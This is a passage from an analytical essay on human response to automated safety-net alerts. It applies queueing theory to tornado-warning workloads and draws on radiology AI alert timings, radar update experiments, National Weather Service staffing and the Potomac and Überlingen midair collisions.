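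Medians can make an alert look safer than it is. Suppose the time available in ten past cases was 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15 and 20 minutes, and that ten timed responses took 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 15 minutes. The median time available is 6 minutes and the median response takes 4, but if any response time can occur in any case, the forecaster is too late in 36 of the 100 possible pairings. If a busy evening doubles every response time, that number rises to 62.

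An office should decide what share of alerts must succeed and design for slow responses and short lead times. These often occur together, because storms that develop quickly leave little time and often come on evenings when the forecaster is slow to respond because several other storms are developing.

### When alerts queue

Let *K* be the number of storms that need a review at each radar update, *s* the minutes each review takes, *u* the minutes between updates and *n* the number of forecasters. Each update brings *Ks* minutes of work, and the forecasters have *un* minutes between them in which to do it:

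load = *Ks* / (*un*)

If eight storms each need a two-minute review at every update, each update brings 16 minutes of work. With updates every five minutes, two forecasters have 10 minutes between them, so the load is 16/10, or 1.6, and they can't keep up. If they take the reviews strictly in order, the backlog grows by six minutes of work with every update. After half an hour it reaches 36 minutes, and a new alert has to wait 18 minutes. If they drop outdated reviews and go round the storms in turn, they get back to each one every eight minutes instead of every five.

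Four forecasters bring the load down to 0.8. In theory, they finish all eight reviews in four minutes and have a minute to spare. In a real outbreak, though, some reviews run long, and several storms may intensify together. Forecasters can't save quiet minutes for later, so they can only clear a backlog in the time left over from new alerts. That is a fifth of their time at a load of 0.8 but only a tenth at 0.9, where the same backlog takes twice as long to clear and more alerts are likely to arrive before it is gone.

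Queueing theory puts numbers on this. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average, one forecaster's alerts wait an average of *s* × load ÷ (1 − load) before the review starts. The Erlang C formula, developed for telephone exchanges, extends the calculation to several people who share a queue. With two-minute reviews, the average waits are:

| Load | Each forecaster has a separate queue | Four forecasters share one queue |
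|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| 0.8 | 8 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 0.9 | 18 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 0.95 | 38 minutes | 8.9 minutes |

These are long-run averages, and a short burst of storms may end before the waits get that long. But alerts tend to arrive in clumps because one radar scan updates every storm, and this clumping makes the waits longer. If every review took exactly two minutes, the waits in the separate queues would be half as long.

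The shared queue is much faster because no alert waits while a colleague sits idle. Forecast offices still often divide the map into sectors, as Norman did on 3 May, because this reduces *s*. A forecaster who has followed a storm for an hour can probably reanalyse it faster than someone seeing it for the first time. Norman could reduce some of the waiting by reassigning sectors, which Quoetone and colleagues list among the decisions made by the two or three staff who shared the job of overseeing the whole event. The office had also reduced *s* by setting up its workstations in advance to call up sequences of radar and satellite products quickly.

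*n* is easy to overestimate. If four forecasters each spend a quarter of their time writing warnings, they provide the reviewing time of three, and the load in the example rises from 0.8 to 1.07.

A safety net makes *K* smaller because only storms that trigger an alert need the extra review. If three of the eight storms trigger one at each update, two forecasters have a load of 0.6. That leaves only 40 percent of their time for everything else, including the analysis that the safety net is supposed to back up.

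The wait in the queue counts towards the time needed. Suppose an alert comes 15 minutes before a tornado. Issuing the warning takes one minute and people need five to reach shelter, which leaves nine minutes. Noticing the alert, finishing the current task, reviewing the storm and deciding take five minutes in all, so the alert can wait up to four minutes. At a load of 0.8, about 54 percent of alerts would wait longer than that in separate queues, compared with 12 percent in a shared queue.

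This gives an estimate of *r*, the chance that a reanalysis succeeds in time. If forecasters correctly judge 70 percent of the storms they reach in time, *r* is 0.32 with separate queues and 0.62 with a shared one. When a warning is worth 50 reanalyses, the *C*/(*rL*) rule sets the threshold for raising an alert at about 6 percent for separate queues and 3 percent for a shared one. An office that reorganises its shifts may therefore need to change the threshold too, even if the algorithm stays the same.

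### Response times in a hospital

Hospital software records response times, data that forecast offices rarely have. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied an AI system that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, on scans from eight hospital sites. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert, with a heat map marking the suspicious area on the key image.

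| What the clock measured | Median, minutes | Mean, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Notification to the radiologist's reaction | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Notification to the final report | 9.1 | 53.9 |
| Time to the final report when the AI had detected a clot and the radiologist hovered over its image | 17.0 | 30.1 |
| The same, when the radiologist did not hover over the image | 18.2 | 52.1 |

The researchers calculated one figure for each of 148 radiologists, then took the median (9.1 minutes) and mean (53.9 minutes) of those figures. The middle half of the radiologists were between 6.6 and 12.2 minutes, so a small number with extremely long times must have pulled the mean up. The gap between the median and the mean therefore reflects differences between radiologists. It doesn't show how often a typical radiologist is slow, which the time test has to allow for and a hospital would need to know before relying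 on the alert.

The first two rows also don't seem to be mainly about detected clots. The radiologists received an average of 702 notifications each, or about 104,000 in all, but the AI detected a clot in only about 5,700 scans, so most of the notifications must have been about something else, presumably scans in which the AI found nothing. The 17 or 18 minutes in the lower rows are a better guide for a safety net than the 9.1 minutes.

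Even those figures don't measure the time needed as defined above. The typical radiologist had already opened 99.7 percent of the scans when the notification arrived, so hardly anyone had to leave another case, whereas a forecaster busy with a different storm would have to. But the time to the final report includes dictating and signing it, which takes much longer than deciding whether there is a clot. The 99 seconds that PRAIM's radiologists typically spent on a safety-net examination are probably closer to *s*, though they also include the first reading.

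The radiologists also had less reason to hurry than a forecaster does. Diagnosis came an average of 3.7 hours after a doctor ordered the scan, so reacting to a notification a minute or two sooner made little difference. Someone with more reason to hurry could therefore respond in less than four minutes. Still, the four-minute figure is a reason not to assume that people will respond within seconds just because an alert is bright orange.

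A fast response may not involve any new analysis. The typical radiologist hovered over the AI's image in about a third of notifications. The software recorded every hover as one minute, so its records don't show how long anyone looked. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI detected, and in the second year they rejected 12 percent. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. If an office times only the final decision, a forecaster who accepts every alert without reading it will get the best score.

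For tornado alerts, a simulation would give better figures. The office could replay an archived outbreak, let alerts arrive while forecasters are working on other storms, and record when each alert fires, when the forecaster opens the velocity image and when they decide. The simulation would need many alerts, because with only 20, an estimate of the time within which forecasters deal with nine alerts in ten depends almost entirely on the slowest two or three.

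### A faster radar

More frequent radar updates increase the time available. If rotation appears between two scans, the algorithm can't detect it until the next one, so the average delay is half the update interval. That is 2.5 minutes with five-minute updates and 30 seconds with one-minute updates. If the software waits for another scan to confirm the rotation, the average delays become 7.5 and 1.5 minutes. The faster updates then save six minutes, which is three times the algorithm's median lead time on 3 May.

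Faster updates also give forecasters more to look at. *Forecaster Performance and Workload* (Wilson, Heinselman and colleagues, 2017) measured both effects with 30 forecasters from 25 National Weather Service offices. Each forecaster worked alone through nine archived cases from an experimental phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically and can scan a storm about once a minute. For each case, ten forecasters received updates about every minute, ten every two minutes and ten every five minutes.

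| Result | 1-minute updates | 2-minute updates | 5-minute updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median lead time, all warnings | 17 min | 14.5 min | 13.6 min |
| Median lead time, first report in each case, two cases left out | 14.5 min | 10.5 min | 5.5 min |
| Median lead time, tornado warnings | 12.7 min | 8 min | 9 min |
| Probability of detection, tornadoes | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| False-alarm ratio, tornado warnings | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

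The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.17). The second row shows a much larger and statistically significant gain, but the researchers left out two cases in which they had already seen that update speed made little difference to lead times. The nine-minute gain is therefore best read as what faster updates can do in favourable cases. It is still sensible to look at first reports, because the first tornado or hailstone of the day is usually the hardest to warn for.

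The benefit of faster updates depended heavily on the storm. In a cluster of supercells that produced one weak tornado, the probability of detection was 0.8 with one-minute updates and 0.1 with five-minute updates. In a line of storms with a tornado that lasted a minute, only five of the 30 forecasters issued a tornado warning before it formed, and faster updates made no clear difference. Faster updates can't speed up a forecaster who is waiting for somebody to confirm a tornado. Wilson and colleagues say some forecasters do wait for confirmation, or prefer not to warn for such tornadoes, because false alarms are so common.

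Participants also rated their mental workload for every five minutes of each case, on a scale from "underutilized" to "excessive". The median was always "relaxed" or "comfortable". But forecasters with one-minute updates gave about twice as many "high" or "excessive" ratings as each of the other groups, and 16 of the 26 "excessive" ratings. Some said they didn't have time to look at all the data or couldn't pick out the important signals. Another 24 ratings were missing, more than half of them from the tornado cases, possibly because the forecasters were too busy. The true number of high ratings may therefore be larger.

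The result would be much worse under the load formula, because cutting *u* from five minutes to one multiplies the load by five. The four forecasters with a load of 0.8 would then have a load of 4. Forecasters avoid this by not giving every new scan a full review. They may glance at most scans and look closely only when something has changed, which makes the average *s* much smaller. For planning, *u* should therefore be the time between the full reviews a storm needs, which depends on how fast the storm is changing. A storm that can produce a tornado within minutes may need a full review every two minutes, even if the radar takes five to complete a scan. The load is then too high, even if the office seems calm.

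The forecasters in the experiment worked without safety-net alerts, ringing phones, colleagues to share the storms with, or the dual-polarisation data that forecasters normally use. The experiment shows that faster updates can give forecasters more time, but not how much of that time a busy office would spend looking at the extra images.

### Forecasters on shift

An office controls the number of forecasters more directly than any other part of the formula, but recent cuts have made that number harder to raise. The National Weather Service lost about 15 percent of its staff in 2025, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (2026). A union official put the loss at about 600 people, most of them experienced staff who took early retirement. Several forecast offices stopped operating full-time, and EconoTimes' *NOAA Workforce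 Fell Nearly 20% in 2025 as Strong El Niño Nears* (2026) reports that the service's leaders told the Department of Commerce that some offices lacked 24-hour coverage that year.

Hiring has since begun to fill the gaps. More than 300 new employees, including forecasters, radar technicians and other specialists, had joined by the end of June 2026, according to Gazeta News' *Serviço Nacional de Meteorologia dos EUA enfrenta temporada de furacões* (2026). The agency was reorganising at the same time, according to Harvey's *National Weather Service in ‘transition’ as hurricane season begins* (2026). At the end of May, NOAA still had nearly 300 fewer meteorologists and hydrologists than in January 2025, by CBS News' count. That figure covers the whole parent agency, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall was among staff who issue warnings.

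A small cut in forecaster time can greatly lengthen the wait at an office that is already busy. A 15 percent cut would raise the load from 0.8 to 0.94. With separate queues and two-minute reviews, the average wait would go from 8 minutes to 32. If one of four forecasters is missing, the load rises from 0.8 to 1.07 and the queue never clears while the outbreak lasts.

We can't tell from national totals how often this happens. Offices call in extra people when they expect severe weather, so a smaller staff may still fill every workstation on a day like 3 May, but that leaves the forecasters tired and the next day's roster empty. The shortage is more likely to matter when storms are worse than forecast, or arrive at night, and there is nobody nearby to call in.

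Inexperience can also raise the load, because a new forecaster will probably take longer to reanalyse an ambiguous storm. If the average review in the four-person office went from two minutes to two and a half, the load would rise from 0.8 to 1 with nobody absent. The service has been recruiting mainly people early in their careers. Alan Gerard, who spent 35 years at the agency, told CBS News that newcomers are meant to work alongside experienced colleagues for a time.

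The weather service handles temporary staff shortages by having neighbouring offices help, a spokeswoman told Gazeta News. This raises *n* in the formula, but the borrowed forecasters may be slower with storms they haven't been following, and a large outbreak may already be keeping them busy at their own offices.

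## How the fallback fails in fast and severe events

In the earlier example, an alert recovered about 15 of every 100 missed tornadoes. An outbreak can lower all four probabilities in that calculation at once. If it cut each by only a fifth, the alert would recover about 6 of every 100.

Averaging the alert's daily recovery rates hides this, because most days are quiet. Suppose forecasters miss one tornado on each of nine quiet days and 11 during a single outbreak, and the alert recovers 40 percent of the misses on the quiet days but 10 percent in the outbreak. The ten daily rates average 37 percent, but the alert recovers only about 24 percent of the 20 missed tornadoes.

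The fallback can fail in four ways. The alert may come too late, or while the forecaster is busy with something else. The forecaster may look again, but too briefly to correct a mistaken judgement. The storms that overload the forecaster may also make the algorithm less accurate.

### Tornadoes too brief to catch

An alert can come too late even when nobody is overloaded. In the phased-array radar experiment described earlier, only five of the 30 forecasters issued a warning for the one-minute tornado before it formed.

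An alert could have helped the other 25 only if it had fired before the tornado formed. If a radar repeats its lowest sweep every five minutes, four out of five one-minute tornadoes begin and end between sweeps. Even with a sweep every two minutes, half of them do. An algorithm may detect a broader circulation beforehand, but many circulations in a line of storms never produce a tornado, so alerting on each one would bring back the problem of false alerts.

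Even a faster algorithm might not have helped all 25, since some of them may have noticed the rotation and chosen not to warn.

When an alert comes early enough, the outcome depends on what the person is doing when it sounds. Forecast offices rarely have a second-by-second record of this, but aviation investigators can often reconstruct one from radio and radar recordings.

### The collision near Washington National Airport

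On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, included a detailed account of events in the control tower in its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

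The tower had a conflict alert, the same kind of safety net as in the air traffic studies described earlier. It sounds a tone and flashes "CA" beside both aircraft on the controller's radar display. The controller then has to judge how serious the conflict is and decide what to do.

One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters that night, and the two jobs had been combined since 3:40 p.m. Under the tower's procedures, a separate controller was normally supposed to handle helicopters until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, but the supervisor could combine the jobs.

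About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, which was circling to land on runway 33. Radio interference prevented the crew from hearing the word "circling". The instructor pilot replied that they had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of an aircraft they can see. The controller approved. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles from the helicopter and was one of five airplanes approaching the airport from the south in the dark.

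The controller intended to tell the jet's crew about the helicopter as well, but he expected the jet to land before the helicopter reached its path, and he turned to other traffic. About 90 seconds before the collision, he had 12 aircraft on his frequencies, five of them helicopters. In the last two minutes, he and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions, and he spent 72 of the 120 seconds talking or listening on the radio.

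| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 | The conflict alert began while the controller was finishing an exchange with a medical helicopter |
| 20 | The controller asked the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight |
| 17 | He told them to pass behind it, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction |
| 15 | The instructor pilot said they had an aircraft in sight and again asked for visual separation, which the controller approved |
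| 7 | The conflict alert stopped |
| 5 | Another airliner called the tower, and the controller was dealing with it when the aircraft collided |
| 0 | The conflict alert began again |

The alert was silent for most of the last seven seconds, when the danger was greatest. Anyone who took the silence to mean the conflict was over would have been wrong.

Six seconds is a quick response for someone in the middle of a radio exchange. The NTSB cites a study of expert tower controllers whose average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. That comparison may overstate the alert's effect, because the controller recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan. As with the 1999 storm at Norman, we can't be sure what would have happened without the alert.

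The NTSB considered the collision preventable in the 26 seconds available. When aircraft are unsafely close, rules from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, call for a safety alert that gives the other aircraft's position and, where feasible, tells the pilot to turn, climb or descend immediately. The NTSB concluded that if the controller had issued one to either crew, that crew could have acted at once to avert the collision. It also noted that under time pressure, asking whether the crew had the jet in sight took less mental effort than composing a safety alert.

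### Who was free to respond

Two other people in the tower might have caught the conflict. One was the assistant controller, whose duties included warning the local controller of traffic conflicts. She recalled that she was writing down what the helicopters were doing when she heard the alert and the local controller's question to the Army crew. The NTSB concluded that she should have given priority to watching aircraft in the air, because the notes could have waited.

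The supervisor was listening to the controller's transmissions on a speaker and looking out of the window. Afterwards, he did not remember the conflict alert sounding. He had been working for more than four hours, over two of them as supervisor, and the NTSB concluded that he was probably less alert as a result. (Controllers' working agreement limits them to two hours without a break, but it does not cover supervisors.)

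In the workload formula, *n* should include only people who can leave what they are doing. Counting everyone in the room would have given three backups here, but one was talking to another aircraft, one was taking notes, and one was probably tired.

Three qualified controllers were on a break elsewhere, and the NTSB concluded that the tower had enough staff to separate the two jobs and should have done so, given the traffic. One controller would then have handled seven airplanes and a second controller five helicopters. The NTSB said only that the helicopter crew might have received a more timely and effective advisory as a result.

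The people who could have asked for another controller misjudged or tolerated the workload, which is partly why the tower didn't bring one in. The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, but the pressure eased when one or two helicopters left. He said he would have asked for the jobs to be separated if he had received two more helicopters. The supervisor thought the tower was working only one helicopter at a time, but it was working between three and five at various points in the last 20 minutes, according to counts from the recordings. The tower's procedures listed factors to consider before combining the jobs but included no tool for assessing the risk as conditions changed.

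### How often the alert sounded

The same alert had sounded many times that evening. In the half hour before the collision, it was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions, though some of these picked up the same alert continuing. Radar recordings show five separate activations in the last 18 minutes. Controllers told investigators that the alert often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths and could continue after they had dealt with a conflict.

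The software uses three methods to detect conflicts. One projects the aircraft's current paths forward, another allows for manoeuvres, and the third measures how close together the aircraft are. The alert looks and sounds the same to the controller whichever method triggers it, and it doesn't distinguish a minor conflict from an imminent collision.

The NTSB also cites a 2007 analysis of 607 conflict alerts at 22 facilities. Controllers did not respond to 44 percent of the alerts in airport areas, and none of those cases led to an operational error. When controllers did act, it was usually before the alert began. An estimated 81 to 87 percent of the alerts were nuisances, an even higher share than in the 2008 study of en route facilities.

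Wilson (2026) named desensitisation as a concern in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board. But the controller spoke to the helicopter crew about six seconds after the alert began, so this accident is poor evidence that frequent alerts had led him to ignore them. The alerts' frequency may still have made it harder to recognise how serious this one was. The NTSB concluded that clearer signs of severity would reduce controllers' mental workload and probably help them react faster to the most critical conflicts. It recommended that the FAA add these signs and train controllers to use the improved system.

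A better alert in the tower might not have prevented the collision. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route and act on warnings, and the system's overreliance on visual separation. It also names the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, the tower team's loss of awareness under the workload of the combined jobs, the lack of safety alerts to the crews, and the Army's failure to ensure pilots understood altimeter errors. Neither the statement nor the list of contributing factors mentions the design of the tower's conflict alert.

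### A second look that repeats the first

The controller did return to the two aircraft. In about five seconds, he asked a question, gave an instruction, heard the crew confirm that they had an aircraft in sight, and approved visual separation a second time.

The NTSB thought expectation was probably guiding the controller's attention. The Army crew had already said they could see the jet, and controllers at the airport had used visual separation successfully for years. He also had reason to expect close encounters to end safely, because he had seen so many that did. Aircraft on the local helicopter routes often came close to airplanes, and records from January 2018 to February 2025 show 348 encounters at 500 feet or less on the two routes the crew used.

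The reply to a quick question can also be weak evidence. The NTSB found that the instructor pilot had reported the traffic in sight without positively identifying the jet. A pilot who is watching the wrong airplane will probably answer "yes" almost as readily as one who is watching the right one. If the first says yes 90 percent of the time and the second 99 percent (invented figures), a "yes" multiplies the odds that the pilot is watching the right airplane by only 1.1. A controller can therefore learn almost nothing from a second check.

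Forecasters can mistake a collapsing supercell for a dying storm. If a forecaster responds to an alert by looking at the same image for another ten seconds, they will see the same signs and probably draw the same conclusion. Evidence that could distinguish the two, such as the storm's earlier cycles, a view from another radar or a spotter's report, takes longer to find.

In the Aberdeen breast-screening study, extra looks that took more than 30 seconds were about four and a half times as likely to find a cancer as shorter ones. Some of that difference must arise because people look longer at suspicious images, and 11 cancers are too few for a precise ratio. It would still be a mistake to plan on 30-second reviews in an emergency and assume that they will be as good as longer ones.

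Timing data alone can hide a drop in *r*, the chance that a reanalysis succeeds in time. If a reanalysis normally takes two minutes and forecasters cut it to 30 seconds during an outbreak, the queue clears four times as fast and the workload looks manageable, but the forecasters may be reaching every storm and correcting fewer mistakes. An office would see this only if it recorded what they examined as well as when they finished.

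### When the software loses the storm

A storm-tracking algorithm has to recognise the same storm from one radar scan to the next. The software usually draws an outline around each storm, called an object, and gives it an identity. After the next scan, it matches the new objects to the old ones. This is straightforward when storms are well separated and each becomes exactly one storm in the next scan.

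When two storms merge or one splits, the tracking software has to determine which identity to keep and whether a new storm has appeared. Tracked objects may vanish, multiply or fuse even though the weather is continuous. In the testbed work of Karstens and colleagues, forecasters used object-based guidance at four levels of automation and had to repair the objects when tracking failed in these ways. Repairs are most likely to be needed when many storms are close together, which is also when forecasters have the least time to make them.

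Fast-moving storms cause similar trouble. A storm moving at 25 metres a second travels 7.5 kilometres between scans five minutes apart. If its neighbour is 5 kilometres ahead, at the next scan the storm will be closer to the neighbour's old position than to its own, and software that matches each object to the nearest old one will match it to the neighbour. A tracker can avoid this by estimating each storm's motion from earlier scans, but a storm that has just formed has none. Scanning every minute reduces the movement between scans to 1.5 kilometres and makes the matching much easier.

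Errors in tracking storms can weaken the alerts in ways that are hard to notice. If the software loses a storm and picks it up again under a new name, the storm's trend restarts just when the forecaster may need to know whether the rotation is strengthening. An alert that requires two consecutive detections also has to start counting again. If a storm splits and both halves keep the parent's record, the software may treat both as covered by the existing warning, even though one half is moving out of the warned area. The software produces extra alerts when it mistakes a storm that the forecaster has just dealt with for a new one.

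The alert in the worked example avoids part of this problem because it checks whether a warning covers the circulation's present location, which doesn't depend on the storm's identity. But if a forecaster decides not to warn for one storm and the software attaches that decision to another, it could suppress an alert the forecaster needs.

Mergers and splits may also affect how tornadoes form and die out. Tanamachi, Heinselman and colleagues (2013) noted in *Objective identification and tracking of merging and splitting storms* that several studies had examined this role. They wanted an objective way to detect mergers and splits in rapidly updated radar data from the outbreak in western Oklahoma on 24 May 2011. If a merger does help to start a tornado, the software could lose track of a storm just as it becomes more dangerous.

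Repairs also take time away from reanalysis. Suppose eight storms each need a 30-second repair every ten minutes. That is four minutes of work in every ten, or 40 percent of one forecaster's time. These figures are invented, but an office could replace them with its own by replaying archived storms and counting how often the identities change. It would need to count outbreak days separately, because a yearly average would mostly reflect days when tracking was easy.

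### The rest of the night of 3 May 1999

The Norman office's experience shows how many sources of information can fail in one severe event. After the F5 tornado passed, the forecasters worked through about seven more hours of severe weather. According to Quoetone and colleagues, as many as four supercells were producing tornadoes at once. Many of the tornadoes came after dark, when much of the local television coverage was still focused on the damage around Oklahoma City. Later that night, tornadoes devastated Stroud and Mulhall, hitting Mulhall twice.

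Spotters became less useful as the damage grew. When the F5 tornado entered populated areas, many of them stopped reporting its location and began reporting the damage. The office eventually had to ask them to leave out the damage, because forecasters needed to know where the tornado was to decide whom to warn next.

Equipment also failed. Workstations locked up, and staff had to reset the incoming radar feed. The Tulsa radar was out of service and the telephones were unreliable, so Norman's staff had to improvise a way to get radar information to the Tulsa office, which needed it for its own warnings. Quoetone and colleagues don't attribute every fault to the storms, and some equipment might have failed on a quiet evening, but the telephone failure was clearly a consequence of the event.

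If the radar feed stopped, the forecaster would have no new images and, at the same time, the algorithm would have no new data in which to find rotation. Unless the display makes the failure obvious, the outage looks the same as an evening when the algorithm has found nothing. This is a reason to show the age of the latest scan next to any list of alerts.

Many of the forecasters also had family or friends in the tornado's path, which made staying focused on the other storms, in the paper's words, "a constant struggle". Quoetone and colleagues believed that any one of the equipment problems could have led to a missed tornado if the staff had handled it badly, but they do not report that any did. The night is therefore better evidence of how the failures combine than of how many tornadoes they cause forecasters to miss.

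### Does severe weather leave no time for analysis?

Severe, widespread storms can leave time for subjective analysis, as they did on the night of 3 May. This is consistent with Karstens and colleagues' warning about such analysis, which does not claim that these storms never leave time for it.

The Norman office kept analysing by dividing the work. It had up to four tornadic supercells and, at times, four workstations issuing warnings. That is roughly one tornadic storm per workstation, although the two peaks may not have coincided and other storms needed watching too. In an office with only one warning forecaster, that person would have had to analyse up to four tornadic supercells alone.

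This counterexample shows that the fallback doesn't always fail, but not how often other offices cope as well. Two of the paper's three authors worked for forecast offices, including Norman's, so the paper is partly the participants' own account. It doesn't record how long anyone spent on each storm. Good verification scores are no substitute, because a forecaster can keep renewing warnings for a well-known tornadic storm with very little new analysis. Offices that cope well with a famous outbreak may also be more likely to have papers written about them.

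The claim combines three things that are better considered separately: how violent the storms are, how many there are, and how quickly they change.

Violence alone does not use up a forecaster's time. It does bring more calls, damage reports and stress, so its effect is mostly indirect.

A large number of storms prevents analysis only when the staff cannot revisit them all in time and nobody is available to take another sector. Norman could divide the work among more people for much of the night, but an office that is already using everyone it can call in cannot.

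Speed is harder to overcome by adding people. By the workload formula, four forecasters who each need two minutes per review can keep up with ten storms if each storm must be reviewed every five minutes, but only four storms if the interval is two minutes. If a tornado forms and ends within a minute, even one forecaster per storm may be too slow. The fallback can then fail with a single weak storm on the radar, so the failure has little to do with severity or coverage.

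The Washington collision shows that an office can have enough people and still lose the chance for a second look if nobody calls them in. Separating the jobs takes time, because a new controller has to learn where the aircraft are and what their pilots intend, and a new forecaster has to learn the history of the storms. The Washington controller's workload rose to 12 aircraft only about 90 seconds before the collision, which was probably too late to hand over half of them safely. But the controller had been handling ten about 13 minutes before the collision, when there was still time to bring somebody in.

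An office could test this narrower claim with its workstation records. For each storm, it would count how often a forecaster opened new velocity data, then compare that count with the number of storms per forecaster and how fast the storms were changing. If severity itself prevents analysis, the count should fall on violent days however many people are on shift. If the limit is instead the number of storms per forecaster and how fast they change, the count should stay steady on a day like 3 May and fall during a fast-moving line of much weaker storms.

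## Choosing what happens when there is no time

If another storm had kept the forecaster in the worked example busy until the tornado formed, no warning would have gone out. Sending no warning was therefore the default, even if nobody in the office ever chose it.

Other fields have chosen different defaults. Airline pilots must follow a collision-avoidance system's commands, some fighter jets pull themselves out of a dive, and earthquake warnings reach the public before anyone checks them. A laboratory can hold back a doubtful result until someone reviews it. The choice depends on how much time there is, how much harm a wrong automatic action would do, and whether anyone could undo it.

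### Acting without an answer

Let *p* be the chance that an alert is right, *L* the loss that the right action would avoid, and *W* the loss that a wrong action would cause. If nobody answers, letting the machine act is better than doing nothing when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

In the earlier example of 10,000 storms, about ten alerts pointed to tornadoes that forecasters had missed, and 495 were false. Having the software issue a warning after every unanswered alert would do more good than harm only if each false warning did less than about a fiftieth of the harm that a correct one prevented. False warnings interrupt people's lives and may make them slower to respond next time, so an office would need evidence before assuming that they do so little harm.

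If someone can undo the action, *W* includes only the harm done before they undo it and any that remains afterwards. For example, wrongly stopping a train delays the passengers by a few minutes, but a blood sample that software wrongly discards can't be recovered.

The software must also distinguish between a forecaster who hasn't answered and one who has decided not to warn. In the worked example, the forecaster records that decision with one keystroke. If they examine the storm, judge it harmless and forget to press the key, the software can't tell that they saw the alert, and an automatic warning would overrule a judgement that may have been sound.

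### When nothing happens

Safety-net alerts usually default to no action if nobody answers in time. This does no harm when the alert is false, as most are, but it means that a real problem is missed if the answer comes late.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructed the last minutes to the second, and their *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) shows that conflict alerts had gone off in two control centres.

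The first alert appeared in Karlsruhe 128 seconds before the collision. The controller there saw the danger and tried to phone the centre in Zurich, which was responsible for the two aircraft. Technicians were working on Zurich's systems that night, and its direct phone lines were down until 55 seconds before the collision. Nobody in Zurich answered Karlsruhe's later calls.

The second alert sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, and nobody in the control room noticed it. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. The maintenance work had also disabled the visual version of the alert. The controller didn't know this, and nothing on his display showed it.

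Even if the controller had heard the sound, it might not have helped. Eleven seconds earlier, he had told the Tupolev to descend, so he could easily have thought the alert was about a conflict he had already resolved.

The investigators recommended that the sound continue until the controller acknowledges it, and that the workstation show when the alert is unavailable. Both changes make an answer more likely, but neither changes the default. If everyone is busy, the system does nothing except keep sounding the alarm.

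A forecast office could also pass an unanswered alert to somebody else. Suppose forecasters have nine minutes to respond, as in an earlier example. If the first forecaster has not opened the images after two minutes, the alert could appear on a colleague's screen with seven minutes left. The office still has to decide what happens if the colleague doesn't answer either.

### A prompt that becomes a command

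Airliners carry a second safety net that doesn't depend on the controller. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance and altitude. It then estimates how long it will be before another aircraft reaches its closest point:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closing speed

Two aircraft closing at 720 knots get a fifth of a nautical mile nearer each second, so at 9.6 nautical miles apart they have 48 seconds left. TCAS makes a similar calculation for altitude and issues an alert only if the aircraft are also at nearly the same height or soon will be. When aircraft are closing very slowly, the estimated time can stay long even when they are dangerously near each other, so TCAS also uses minimum distances.

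The first alert, a traffic advisory, prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. They must not manoeuvre because of it. If the danger continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is a command to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. The thresholds in the FAA's booklet on the system depend on altitude:

| Altitude in feet | Prompt to look, seconds before closest approach | Command to manoeuvre, seconds before | Seconds between them |
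|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 (above ground) | 20 | None | – |
| 1,000 to 2,350 (above ground) | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Above 20,000 | 48 | 35 | 13 |

The pilots therefore have 10 to 15 seconds for something like a reanalysis. Once the system commands a manoeuvre, it is designed for them to begin within five seconds, or two and a half if it strengthens or reverses the command. Near the ground it gives no commands, so the jet in the 2025 Washington collision, which was about to land, was too low to receive one.

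TCAS can choose the manoeuvre because it has few options. It commands only vertical movements, and it compares the separation that climbing or descending would produce. If both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate by data link so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other gets a command to descend. A tornado warning involves many more choices, including its area, duration and wording.

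The FAA says that TCAS makes near mid-air collisions less than a tenth as common as they would be without it, although the system also causes a few. That estimate comes from safety studies, and the benefit shrinks when pilots don't respond as the software's designers expected.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

Both aircraft in the Überlingen collision had working TCAS, and both systems gave their commands in time. But the Zurich controller had just given the Tupolev's crew the opposite instruction.

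| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS prompts the crew to look | TCAS prompts the crew to look |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly | |
| 36 | The crew begins to descend as TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent, and the pilot obeys about two seconds later |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
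| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports the descent by radio, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb, but the crew continues to descend | |

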